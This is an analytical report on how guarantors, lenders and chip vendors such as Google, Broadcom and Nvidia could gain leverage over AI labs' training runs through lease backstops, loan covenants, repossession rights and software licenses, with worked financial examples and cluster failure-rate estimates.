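The agreement treats other breaches differently. Suppose the lease requires Fluidstack to make sure its customers obey the law, a regulator forbids a training run, and Anthropic continues anyway. To end the lease for that reason, Akela must give Google at least 30 days' notice. Google may take over the lease but does not have to. If it declines, its agreement with Akela ends when the notice period does, and Google owes no termination fee.

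| Reason for the default | Can Google walk away without paying? |
|---|---|
| Missed rent or insolvency | No, it must take over the lease or pay the termination fee |
| Any other breach, such as a forbidden use | Yes |

Google's guarantee therefore makes Akela tougher about unpaid rent and more cautious about everything else. After a missed payment, Akela can insist on its rights because Google must either replace the tenant or pay. If Akela evicted Fluidstack over a training run, it could lose both its tenant and the guarantee while still owing its lenders, who would probably try to stop the eviction.

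Only Akela can decide to end the lease, and Google's rights to 14% of TeraWulf's shares wouldn't let it tell Akela what to do. But if Akela ended the lease, Google could take over a scarce, fully equipped building because a competitor had broken the rules.

### Google's backstop in Kentucky

In its newer deal with TeraWulf, Anthropic rents directly from the company, without an intermediary. In July 2026 it leased about 401 megawatts at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. The 20-year leases cover three buildings and should bring TeraWulf $19 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. That averages $950 million a year, or 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic is unlikely to miss the rent unless the whole company is in serious trouble.

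TeraWulf has to pay for construction before the rent begins, in stages, from late 2027. In November 2026 it announced Google's backstop and a construction contract with the engineering company Fluor (The Datatech Times, 2026, *TeraWulf lands Google credit backstop for $19bn Anthropic data campus*). In early December it was preparing to sell about $5 billion of bonds and add about $1 billion of its own money (Faisal, 2026, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*). In July it had been seeking $3.5 billion of debt.

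TeraWulf filed the form of the Google agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 4. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that, for the first six years of coverage, Google can't walk away from a lease if its TPUs in the building can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment.

The Kentucky agreement resembles the New York one, except that only Google's TPUs count toward the 50%, while in New York any equipment does. If the three buildings were equal in size, each would have about 134 megawatts for Anthropic's equipment, and Google would be firmly committed to a building once it held TPUs that could use 67 megawatts. If Anthropic filled the same building with Nvidia chips, Google would have more freedom to leave.

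TeraWulf's bond investors therefore have a reason to prefer TPUs, though this doesn't oblige Anthropic to use them. But Anthropic chooses its chips late so that suppliers have to compete, and a guarantee that is stronger with one supplier's chips gives that supplier an advantage. Anthropic had already agreed in April 2026 to take several gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027, so it may have planned to put TPUs in Hawesville anyway.

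Faisal, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that Google will guarantee the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade credit rating, which rating agencies give to companies they consider fairly likely to repay their debts. After that, TeraWulf and its lenders would rely on Anthropic alone for the rent, and Google would presumably lose any rights that came with the guarantee.

If Anthropic stopped paying before then, Google would have to decide how to treat a company it partly owns and sells chips to. It might take over the building, as it can in New York, and effectively become Anthropic's landlord. A building designed for TPUs would suit Google well, since it could use the machines for its own models or rent them to cloud customers.

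### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

OpenAI needed similar help with its campus in Pike County, Ohio. In late July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion. The guarantee would have covered the construction debt and OpenAI's lease but not the chips, which OpenAI might buy in a separate deal worth up to $350 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% the next morning. Investors worried that Nvidia was using its money to support demand for its own products.

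On August 17, Nvidia settled on a smaller commitment, agreeing to guarantee up to $105 billion (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). The guarantee supports the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Nvidia has an option to support another 3.75 gigawatts (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenAI's lease with SB Energy covers all 8 gigawatts.

*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) focuses on the difference between Nvidia's final guarantee and the July figure. Much of the difference is because the final guarantee covers a smaller part of the campus. It is worth up to $24.7 billion a gigawatt, so extending it to all 8 gigawatts on the same terms would bring the total to about $198 billion. If the July figure covered all 8 gigawatts, Nvidia reduced its support per gigawatt by about a fifth and left half of the campus for later.

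Nvidia's promise also works differently from Google's in New York. The State of AI reports that Nvidia calls the contracts "residual value guaranties" in its regulatory filing. In this kind of guarantee, a company agrees to pay the difference if a property is worth less than a set amount at an agreed time or after an agreed event. Meta made a similar promise to the investors in its Hyperion data center.

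Suppose Nvidia guaranteed that part of the campus would be worth $40 billion if OpenAI's lease ended early. If OpenAI left and SB Energy could sell that part for only $30 billion, Nvidia would owe the $10 billion difference. It wouldn't necessarily have to pay OpenAI's monthly rent or move into the building. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told critics of the deal, "OpenAI will pay the lease."

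Nvidia may have to pay for more than empty buildings. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* reports that the guarantee covers power and transmission costs as well as the data center, which helps explain the $105 billion cap. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power connections for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment would cost about $66 billion, assuming that cooling and other overheads take another sixth of the site's power.

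In return, Nvidia gets exclusive chip sales and equity in the landlord, SB Energy, according to Smalera (2026) in *Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease*. The campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, three times as much as OpenAI did, although it may have paid a different price for its shares.

The exclusivity affects OpenAI even if it never misses a payment. If Nvidia raised its prices or sent its newest chips to another customer first, OpenAI couldn't fill the Ohio buildings with chips from a competitor. It would have to wait, pay more or leave expensive space empty.

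Nvidia also has influence over the second half of the campus, because it alone decides whether to extend the guarantee. If it refuses, SB Energy may have to find another guarantor or pay more to borrow, and construction could slow. Nvidia could ask for new conditions in return for extending the guarantee, such as a larger chip order. It could even ask for a limit on what OpenAI trains there, but it would have little reason to, because it earns more when labs train larger models.

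Nvidia might be able to bring in another customer if OpenAI left. Latham & Watkins (2026), Nvidia's law firm, called the deal a "hosting and guarantee transaction", and Nvidia announced that it had "secured" the capacity, with OpenAI as the customer. That wording is consistent with OpenAI holding the lease and Nvidia having some claim to the space if the lease ends. But SB Energy would still own the campus, and guaranteeing its value would not by itself let Nvidia choose the next tenant.

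### Insurance, or a way to regain control

| | New York | Kentucky | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Google | Google | Nvidia |
| Tenant | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Known limit | $3.2 billion | Ends if Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating | $105 billion |
| Link to the guarantor's chips | None in the 50% test | TPUs make Google's commitment firmer | Only Nvidia equipment |

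Bond investors have mostly treated Google's backstop as insurance. TeraWulf received more than $10 billion in orders when it sold $3.2 billion of bonds for the New York campus in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *'Google Backstop' Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Rating agencies still put the bonds just below investment grade, which makes sense if Google covers the tenant's failure but leaves investors with other risks, such as late construction.

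The contracts support this view in important ways. Google has no right to interfere while Fluidstack pays its rent and keeps its other promises. During the first six years, Google may have to take over a building it doesn't want, a burden that a company looking only for control would try to avoid. It would also be strange for Google to let its role at Anthropic's Kentucky site end as soon as Anthropic's credit improved if it wanted lasting power over the site.

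Even the TPU condition could be ordinary caution. An insurer prefers to cover property it can sell or use after a loss. Google knows how to run TPUs and has customers for them, so it can accept a firmer duty to take over a building full of them than one full of another company's chips.

Brinsa argues that backstops begin to look less like insurance and more like ownership when AI revenue arrives late. The New York agreement partly supports this argument. Google can take over the lease after a breach even when it has no duty to. It can become Anthropic's effective landlord, put its own people on the site and require Anthropic to leave after 12 months. If it rejects the lease instead, it may become the main owner of the company that controls the building.

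After a default, Google would therefore resemble a cloud provider in that a competitor would decide whether Anthropic could keep using the site. But a cloud provider may be able to suspend an account within minutes because of what a customer is doing. In New York, even if it dislikes a model, Google has to wait for somebody else to miss a payment or break the lease, and on the dates above it couldn't end the lease until 17 days after the missed rent.

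The insurance reading fits better while the lab and any company between it and the landlord are financially healthy, and the control reading becomes more convincing as they run short of money. If Anthropic's revenue fell sharply in 2029 and it couldn't pay its rent in Hawesville, Google could offer to cover several months in exchange for a larger TPU order or a longer cloud contract. Google might not push too hard, because if Anthropic collapsed, Google would lose a major chip customer and its shares in Anthropic would be worth less. But Anthropic would have few other companies to ask, because any new guarantor would be taking on a tenant that had already missed a payment.

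## Lenders and the companies that own leased chips

Google and Nvidia back these deals with their credit, but most of the cash comes from banks, insurers and private credit funds that lend their clients' money directly to companies. These lenders don't directly control the servers or the data centers, so they have power over a training run only if a loan gives them rights over the chips or the rent, or if the lab needs to borrow again.

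### How a lender gains control

A bank usually takes security when it lends. Security is a legal claim on property that the bank can sell if the borrower fails to repay. When the borrower is a company that leases out chips, the security normally covers the chips, the lease and the account that receives the rent. The claim on the lease lets the bank collect rent directly from the tenant after a default. Control of the account lets the bank make sure the rent pays the interest before the company's owners receive anything.

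The loan agreement also includes covenants, which may require the borrower to insure the chips, report its finances, keep a minimum amount of cash, and get the lender's consent before selling equipment or taking on more debt. Breaking a covenant can be an event of default even if the borrower has made every payment on time. Lenders often respond by asking for a fee or better terms. Sometimes they waive the breach, as SpaceX's banks did when xAI's debt pushed SpaceX over its borrowing limit.

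Lenders pay out large chip loans in stages, as they do construction loans. Before each stage, the borrower typically has to show that the earlier chips have arrived and work, that the lease is still in force and that nobody is in default. If it can't, the lender may withhold the rest of the loan.

After an event of default, the lender can accelerate the loan, which means demanding the whole balance at once. A company that exists only to own chips can't raise that much quickly, so acceleration usually leads to a new agreement or a sale of the chips.

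| Tool | When the lender can use it | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new loan | At any time | None |
| Withhold the next release | When the borrower hasn't met a condition | None on installed chips, but fewer arrive later |
| Demand a fee or new terms | After a broken covenant | Usually none |
| Accelerate the loan | After an event of default | None while the tenant keeps its chips |
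| Take back or disable the chips | Usually after the tenant stops paying | Could stop it |

Disabling the chips is the closest a lender or chip owner comes to a cloud provider's power to suspend an account. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, the owner of leased equipment can repossess it without a court order after a serious default, as long as the owner does so peacefully. The owner can also disable business equipment without removing it, which for a rack of chips could mean disconnecting the power. But the owner's technicians have to reach the rack, and if the lab's guards turned them away, the owner would have to go to court.

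A lab could also file for bankruptcy, which in the United States automatically halts repossession. A company reorganizing under Chapter 11 can normally continue using leased equipment while it decides whether to keep the lease, and it may not have to pay rent on time for the first 60 days. The owner can ask the court for protection sooner, but a lab that had stopped paying might still be able to train on the chips for weeks.

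### Loans to a lab and loans to a vehicle

Anyone who lends directly to a lab can set covenants for the lab's whole business. The lender could limit the lab's other borrowing or require it to keep a year's rent in cash. In principle, the lender could also require outside testing before a large training run. If the lab breached a covenant, the lender could demand its money back.

Anthropic has at least one prospective lender of this kind. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, warns of potential conflicts of interest in the loan. Broadcom, which co-designs Google's TPUs, earns money when Anthropic takes more chips, but as a lender it would normally want Anthropic to avoid taking on more than it can pay for. Broadcom might give a borrower in difficulty more time, but only if the borrower kept ordering chips.

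Most of the money for leased chips goes instead to a special-purpose vehicle like Valor's. The lab's promises in the lease are to the vehicle. The lenders' covenants bind the vehicle, which does no AI research or training. If the lab pays its rent and keeps its other promises, the lenders have no claim against the lab.

The vehicle could still default while the lab was paying rent, for example by breaking a reporting covenant. The lenders could then replace the vehicle's managers or sell the chips to a new owner, but they would want the lease to continue because the rent repays them. A careful lab would ask for a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lenders promise to let the lease continue.

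### The AI XPV financing

AI XPV Platform, which leases Google's TPUs to Anthropic, is the largest chip-leasing vehicle to have started buying equipment. In June 2026 investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to it, enough for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity. Funds managed by Apollo led the deal, with Blackstone and several global banks.

Epoch AI reports that the debt is divided into three tranches, groups of lenders with different places in the line for repayment. The senior A1 and A2 lenders are repaid before the junior B lenders. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, the vehicle also has about $800 million of equity, which takes the first loss.

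| Layer | Amount | Return | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% interest | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% interest | No |
| Equity | About $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | No |

Equity is only about 2% of AI XPV's total funding, compared with 35% in Valor's February purchase for SpaceX. Valor's lenders could therefore recover their money even if the chips lost a third of their value, but AI XPV's lenders have almost no such cushion. They rely on Anthropic's rent and, for the senior tranches, on Broadcom.

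Anthropic leases the racks for five years. If its rent repays all the debt in equal annual payments at an average interest rate of about 6%, it will pay roughly $8.2 billion a year, or 12% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could lose much of its business and still pay this, although it has many other expenses.

Broadcom described its backstop in its quarterly report of June 2026, without naming Anthropic. The guarantee grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as the customer pays rent. Broadcom's maximum exposure is $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of it before the last racks arrive.

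The gap between the A2 and B interest rates gives a rough idea of how risky lenders consider Anthropic by itself. The B lenders get an extra 2.75 percentage points a year. If the A2 loan carried no risk and the B lenders would lose everything in a default, the extra interest would cover their average loss at a default risk of about 2.5% a year. Lenders usually want more than their average loss covered, so they may have thought a default less likely than that. Epoch AI cautions that the gap reflects the B lenders' lower priority for repayment as well as the missing guarantee.

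### A default with all the debt outstanding

Anthropic stops paying just after the last racks arrive, the lease ends, and Broadcom has the racks sold for $12 billion, about a third of what they cost. The calculation below rests on several simplifications:

- The vehicle has borrowed the full $34.5 billion and repaid none of it.
- There is no unpaid interest, and the sale costs nothing.
- Nobody recovers any unpaid rent from Anthropic.
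- Broadcom covers the whole senior shortfall, up to $29 billion.

The senior lenders are owed $30 billion. They receive the $12 billion from the sale, and Broadcom pays the remaining $18 billion. The junior lenders lose their $4.5 billion, and the owners lose their $0.8 billion.

| Racks sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $29 billion | $0 |
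| $12 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion | $0 |
| $24 billion | $24 billion | $6 billion | $0 |
| $32 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $2 billion |

The junior lenders receive nothing unless the racks sell for more than $30 billion, or 85% of their original cost. Used chips are unlikely to sell for that much, so early in the lease the junior lenders depend almost entirely on Anthropic's payments.

The result depends on how the $29 billion limit works. capefearadvisors describes Broadcom's true exposure as the limit minus whatever is recovered from the racks. On that reading, Broadcom would pay $17 billion in the example, and the senior lenders would lose $1 billion.

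The full debt will probably never be outstanding at once, because Anthropic starts paying rent while racks are still arriving. After three years of equal payments, the balance would be about $15 billion. If the tranches shrink at the same pace, $13 billion of that would be senior debt. If the racks then sold for $6 billion, Broadcom would owe $7 billion.

Nobody can predict the sale price with much confidence. A TPU rack is harder to sell than an ordinary server because a buyer needs suitable software as well as power and space. Google would be an obvious buyer, and if it were the only serious one, it could offer a low price.

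### Who controls the chips after a default

According to Broadcom's filing, the company may take over the lease or have the racks sold after a default. The lenders might have been expected to keep that choice for themselves.

If Broadcom takes over the lease, it becomes the vehicle's tenant and owes the rent. It could then rent the racks to another customer. If that customer paid 70% of Anthropic's rent, Broadcom would lose about $2.5 billion a year, or $12.3 billion over five years. If it instead sold the racks for $12 billion, it would lose $18 billion immediately. So Broadcom would probably prefer to keep the chips working if it could find a customer.

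The junior lenders would also much prefer a takeover. It keeps the rent coming and could repay them in full, while a $12 billion sale leaves them with nothing. The senior lenders care less because Broadcom covers most of their loss either way.

The next user might be one of Anthropic's competitors, because Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend their platform to serve several frontier labs, including OpenAI. Broadcom could instead let Anthropic continue on new terms, which Anthropic would find hard to refuse if it had just failed to make payments of $8.2 billion a year.

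Broadcom would need the buildings as well. At the sites where Fluidstack rents space for Anthropic, Google may be able to take over a failed lease. If Anthropic's collapse caused Fluidstack to fail too, Google and Broadcom, which design TPUs together, could end up controlling both the chips and the space they occupy, while the banks and funds that had financed nearly everything would mostly be waiting to be repaid.

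### Refusing money before a default

As long as Anthropic pays its rent, the lenders' main power over AI XPV is to withhold money they have not yet released. Epoch AI expects about 16 releases over a little more than a year, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Each would average about $2.2 billion, enough for more than 60 megawatts of racks.

If the lenders stopped after eight equal releases, Anthropic would have half of its racks and would keep paying rent on them. A run already on those racks could continue, but one that needed the full gigawatt would have to wait until Anthropic found another lender or moved other work off its existing chips.

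But the lenders gave up much of their freedom to withhold money when they signed. Apollo (2026) says the companies designed the deal to provide "committed, certain capital across a multi-year draw schedule". A lender that withheld money because it disliked Anthropic's next model would break its promise unless the contract allowed this.

Apollo, Broadcom and Epoch AI mention no conditions on model safety or on what Anthropic may train in their accounts of the deal. The loan agreement could still contain some, since the tranche terms come from people describing the deal and not from a filed contract, as capefearadvisors points out. The closest thing in the filings to a condition on Anthropic's conduct is Broadcom's statement to investors in April that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

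Lenders have no such obligation to finance the next vehicle. They can turn it down because they fear a fall in AI revenue, already hold too much AI debt, or think the lab is reckless, and they don't have to give a reason. This matters a great deal to a lab that plans to use several times more computing power within a few years. The platform's backers want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would need close to $700 billion if the racks cost as much per gigawatt as AI XPV's.

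### The $63 billion sequel

Anthropic needed another financing vehicle within five months. On October 26, 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries start in 2027. The bankers called the deal Project North Star.

Its structure resembles AI XPV's. The senior debt is about $43.5 billion, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Broadcom supports the senior lenders, and Blackstone is the largest known lender behind them.

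The deal nearly failed. 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that some of the banks considered leaving because they thought the pay was too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the last weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher interest rates and a firmer promise to cover losses.

Under that promise, Broadcom must pay the shortfall if the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the outstanding lease amounts. If Anthropic still owed $60 billion, 72.5% would be $43.5 billion, the same as Reuters' figure for the senior debt. If the racks then sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $23.5 billion.

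The junior lenders, who have no such support, wanted a higher return than in June. A week before the announcement, Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* that Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return above 10%. The June junior tranche paid 8.5%, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because a total return can include fees and discounts as well as interest. On the roughly $18 billion of junior debt that 董 reports, an extra 1.5 percentage points would cost $270 million a year, which Anthropic would presumably pay through its rent.

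North Star also makes Broadcom's guarantees less dependable, because Anthropic's failure could trigger both. Broadcom's support for the two vehicles could reach about $72.5 billion, though the first guarantee should be shrinking by the time the second peaks. That total is nearly seven times the $10.5 billion of cash that Broadcom's operations generated in the quarter that ended in early May 2026. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would owe this money just as it lost one of its most important customers. According to KSL, the rating agency Moody's warned that several such deals in a short time would increase Broadcom's risk.

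Broadcom's $42 billion loan to Anthropic may overlap with North Star's senior debt, so adding it to the total could count the same money twice. The two amounts are very close, which suggests that the banks may have taken over part of what Broadcom had promised to lend.

### Was finance scarce in 2026?

In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier labs' computing power. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for chips and buildings under a plan Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. They had arranged much of the lending before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. The $4.5 billion junior tranche was especially good evidence for Epoch's conclusion, because those lenders had no guarantee from Broadcom.

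A day earlier, Stan (2026) had argued nearly the opposite in *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent*. Nvidia had just brought six large investment firms into a plan to finance more than $500 billion of AI infrastructure, and Stan took this as an admission that even Nvidia could not support its customers alone. The plan fits Epoch AI's view at least as well, since six other firms were ready to join Nvidia when it reached the limit of what it would guarantee by itself.

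Signs of strain grew over the following weeks. According to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, an account of reporting by The Information, the last four high-yield bond issues for data centers all sold below face value, compared with only three of the ten before them. CleanSpark, a cryptocurrency miner building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and still had to pay 7.875% interest. Meta is a far safer tenant than any stand-alone lab, so investors were probably worried about whether CleanSpark could finish the building.

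Three large banks had also become more careful about data center loans. One of them, Société Générale, had led the $7.1 billion loan for the Stargate site at Abilene. Another, Sumitomo Mitsui, had helped lead $18 billion of loans for Oracle's New Mexico site. Oracle had just tried to excuse itself from some of its obligations at that site because the power supply was delayed. People close to the loan said Oracle would have to pay its rent even if the site got no electricity, but other lenders began to read their contracts more closely anyway.

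None of this had forced a major borrower to withdraw a deal, and the $63 billion financing for North Star followed. Hock Tan said, correctly, that the financing showed "that there is capital available", though he had just paid more to get it.

AI shares then fell sharply on November 5. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported four days later that some banks were reluctant to finance further deals even with support from companies such as Google. Their reluctance calls into question Epoch AI's assumption that lenders would keep accepting guarantees from stronger companies. However, the report relied on unnamed sources describing a change over only a few days, and frightened lenders often return once prices settle.

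Some of the limits are less likely to pass quickly. A bank may decline a project it believes in because it already holds too many similar loans. At JPMorgan, the loan category that includes data centers had grown from 8% to 12% of its commercial property loans in three years. Reuters cites a Goldman Sachs projection that hyperscalers alone will issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. Anthropic's financing vehicles will compete with Amazon and Google for many of the same investors.

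The lending market stayed open. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, dropped a planned bond sale in October and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead. TeraWulf was still preparing its bond sale for Anthropic's Kentucky site in early December.

Epoch AI was right about Anthropic through October, and probably beyond. Anthropic got its money, but at a higher price and with more support from Broadcom. Smaller suppliers had more trouble raising money. According to 董, Morgan Stanley roughly doubled the yield on about $300 million of bonds for a data center that Lambda runs in Kansas City and still found few buyers. That could also hurt Anthropic, since part of its future capacity depends on Lambda securing a building.

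### Whether scarce money gives lenders more power

Lenders gain power over unsigned deals. The banks in North Star got better terms in a weekend because Broadcom would have struggled to replace them. With fewer lenders in the market, each refusal is also more likely to delay a cluster.

Lenders gain much less power from loans they have already made. The North Star banks have promised to lend at capped interest rates and plan to sell about half of their loans to bond investors in early 2027. If investors want higher rates by then, the banks will have to sell at a loss or keep the loans. Neither option gives them a right to change Anthropic's lease.

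A shortage of loans would even weaken the threat to take the chips back. Most buyers of a gigawatt of used TPUs would have to borrow, so if lenders were turning AI companies away, fewer buyers could bid and the price would fall. In the AI XPV example, a drop in the sale price from $24 billion to $12 billion would triple Broadcom's bill. Broadcom and the junior lenders would then have a stronger reason to give Anthropic more time.

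When lenders have had the upper hand, they have asked for higher rates, faster repayment and stronger guarantees. Reuters found them examining construction deadlines and the conditions under which large customers could cancel. A lender might start asking about model safety if it thought an accident or a government order could cut off a lab's revenue. It could then require, for example, prompt notice of serious incidents. Requiring the lab to pay no matter what happens is a simpler protection.

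Equipment leases of this kind usually require rent even when the equipment sits idle. If Anthropic paused training for three months because it was worried about a model, and left AI XPV's racks idle, it would still owe about $2 billion in rent. It could use the racks to serve customers during the pause, if it had enough demand. But the lease would give it a reason to end the pause early, and that reason would grow stronger as it financed more of its computing power this way.

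## Chip vendors after the chips are delivered

A lab that leases its chips must keep paying rent, while a lab that buys them owes nothing more for the hardware. Both still need the company that designed the chips to supply software and most replacement parts, and to sell them their next cluster.

Nvidia already sets conditions on new sales. In late 2026 it began asking neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, for lists of their customers before allocating them chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). It can also reclaim chips if the data center meant for them falls behind schedule. Some sellers of Nvidia chips now reportedly refuse to sell to any neocloud that rents capacity to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Earlier in November, Nvidia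 had only told its partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*).

The US government was behind much of this. Since November 19, overseas data centers have needed a license to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. But the episode also shows that a vendor can choose who uses its chips as well as who buys them. Nvidia could ask an American lab for a safety policy before filling an order, but it has much less leverage once the chips are running.

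### What the lab still needs

| Supply | What it does | If the vendor stops providing it |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Let the operating system use the chips | Installed versions keep working |
| Libraries, such as Nvidia's CUDA | Help turn a training program into instructions for the chips | Installed versions keep working, without new fixes |
| Firmware | Starts and manages the chip from inside | Installed firmware keeps working |
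| Security updates | Close holes that attackers could use | The risk of a break-in grows |
| Spare parts and warranty repairs | Replace broken chips, boards and switches | The cluster slowly shrinks |
| Field engineers | Find faults that the lab's staff can't | Repairs take longer |

Labs usually avoid changing drivers and libraries during a training run because a new version can introduce errors. A run can therefore finish on the software it started with. Firmware is harder to replace than drivers or libraries because Nvidia's data center chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed, so a lab can keep the old version but can't write its own.

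Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which both supplied Colossus, handle many repairs. But they get the chips from Nvidia, so they could help only until their own stocks ran out.

### Limits in Nvidia's licenses

A lab can own a chip without owning the software that runs it. NVIDIA's February 2025 driver license lets customers use the drivers on machines they own or lease, so it covers chips leased from a vehicle like Valor's. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) covers CUDA, and a separate NVIDIA agreement (2026) covers its business software. A frontier lab may have negotiated different terms.

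| License | When Nvidia can end it |
|---|---|
| Drivers | Automatically after any breach, or if the customer sues Nvidia over the software |
| CUDA | After a breach that the customer doesn't fix within 30 days; after a lawsuit over the software; or if Nvidia decides that continued use is "no longer commercially viable" |
| Business software | After a breach, with 30 days to fix it, or 5 for a missed payment; or where Nvidia reasonably judges that the law requires it |

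The driver license also describes the customer's right as "revocable", without explaining when Nvidia may revoke it. Nvidia could argue that it needs no reason. A lab would reply that the license has a separate termination clause, which lists only breaches and lawsuits. The CUDA clause on commercial viability gives Nvidia a clearer way to end a license without a breach. Nvidia can also withdraw many of its free software products on 30 days' notice under the business agreement.

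None of the licenses limits how capable a model may be, so a lab could comply with all their terms while training a model that its own staff considered dangerous. All three require lawful use. The business agreement adds ethics terms, NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI*, but these prohibit only illegal uses, such as unlawful surveillance.

Nvidia forbids some uses that may be legal. Its April 2026 terms for AI products bar customers from using the software for emotion recognition. Its business agreement also forbids using the software to develop competing products. OpenAI, which has been designing its own chip with Broadcom, would have more reason to worry about that clause than about anything on model safety.

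Nvidia could add a clause to its driver license limiting very large training runs, much as cloud providers restrict cryptocurrency mining. It would struggle to apply the clause to drivers already in use, because both sides must sign any change to the license. It could put the limit in the license for its next driver, but a lab could keep using the old driver until it bought chips that needed the new one.

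The business agreement gives Nvidia some ability to check for breaches. Nvidia can normally audit a customer once a year, and some of its software collects usage data. An audit might show how many chips run a product, but Nvidia would learn little about the model from that.

### What happens when a license ends

When any of these licenses ends, the customer must stop using the software and destroy its copies. The software doesn't enforce this itself. Nvidia's virtual GPU product, which divides a chip among several users, does check for a valid license while it runs, but a lab training on whole chips doesn't need that product.

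If the lab carried on, Nvidia would have to go to court. The CUDA and business licenses let it seek an urgent court order in any jurisdiction. The driver license sends most disputes to arbitration but still lets Nvidia ask a court to protect its intellectual property. A judge might act within days, but Nvidia would have to explain why it couldn't wait for damages, and the lab would argue that stopping would set it back by months. Nvidia could win, particularly if the breach was clear, but it would need the judge to stop the run.

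A lab could recover almost nothing if Nvidia wrongly ended a license, because Nvidia limits its total liability to $5 under the driver license and $10 under the CUDA license. A lab that spent billions of dollars on chips would presumably want better protection in its purchase contract.

### How long a cluster could run without Nvidia

A lab's chips would keep running after a vendor terminated its license, but they would eventually break. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At that rate, 100 chips would have about 17 interruptions a year.

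*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a later estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. Scaling up Meta's failure rate to that size gives almost exactly the same figure, so the estimate may be based on Meta's data and may not independently confirm it.

Many of these failures don't require a new chip. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that engineers can solve by restarting the job on the same hardware from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. A restart solved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Between 27% and 77% of failures therefore needed more than a restart.

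Applying those shares to Meta's rate gives 5 to 13 of the more serious failures per 100 chips each year. Fewer chips would fail permanently, because a reset fixes some of these failures and others come from cables, servers or software.

IBM reported a worse experience, with hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and many failures needing repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). IBM may have counted whole servers instead of chips, so its figures are best treated as a pessimistic case.

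Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and no spares, Nvidia stops all support, and the lab repairs nothing. Every serious failure then removes one chip for good.

| Assumption | Chips lost in a 90-day run | Time to lose 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rate, 27% serious | About 1,150 | 26 months |
| Meta's rate, 77% serious | About 3,300 | 9 months |
| IBM's low rate | About 6,000 | 5 months |
| IBM's high rate | About 15,000 | 2 months |

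The losses could be larger in Nvidia's current racks, which typically have two GPUs on each board. If technicians had to discard the whole board each time, they would lose chips twice as fast. Newer chips may also fail more often. *Leto* cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100, possibly because it has more memory.

Labs can reduce failures without the vendor's help. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which faulty chip computation was once the leading cause of interruptions. After engineers worked on particular faults and isolated bad chips quickly, its share fell to 7.4%. Memory faults caused 22.9% of interruptions. The job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

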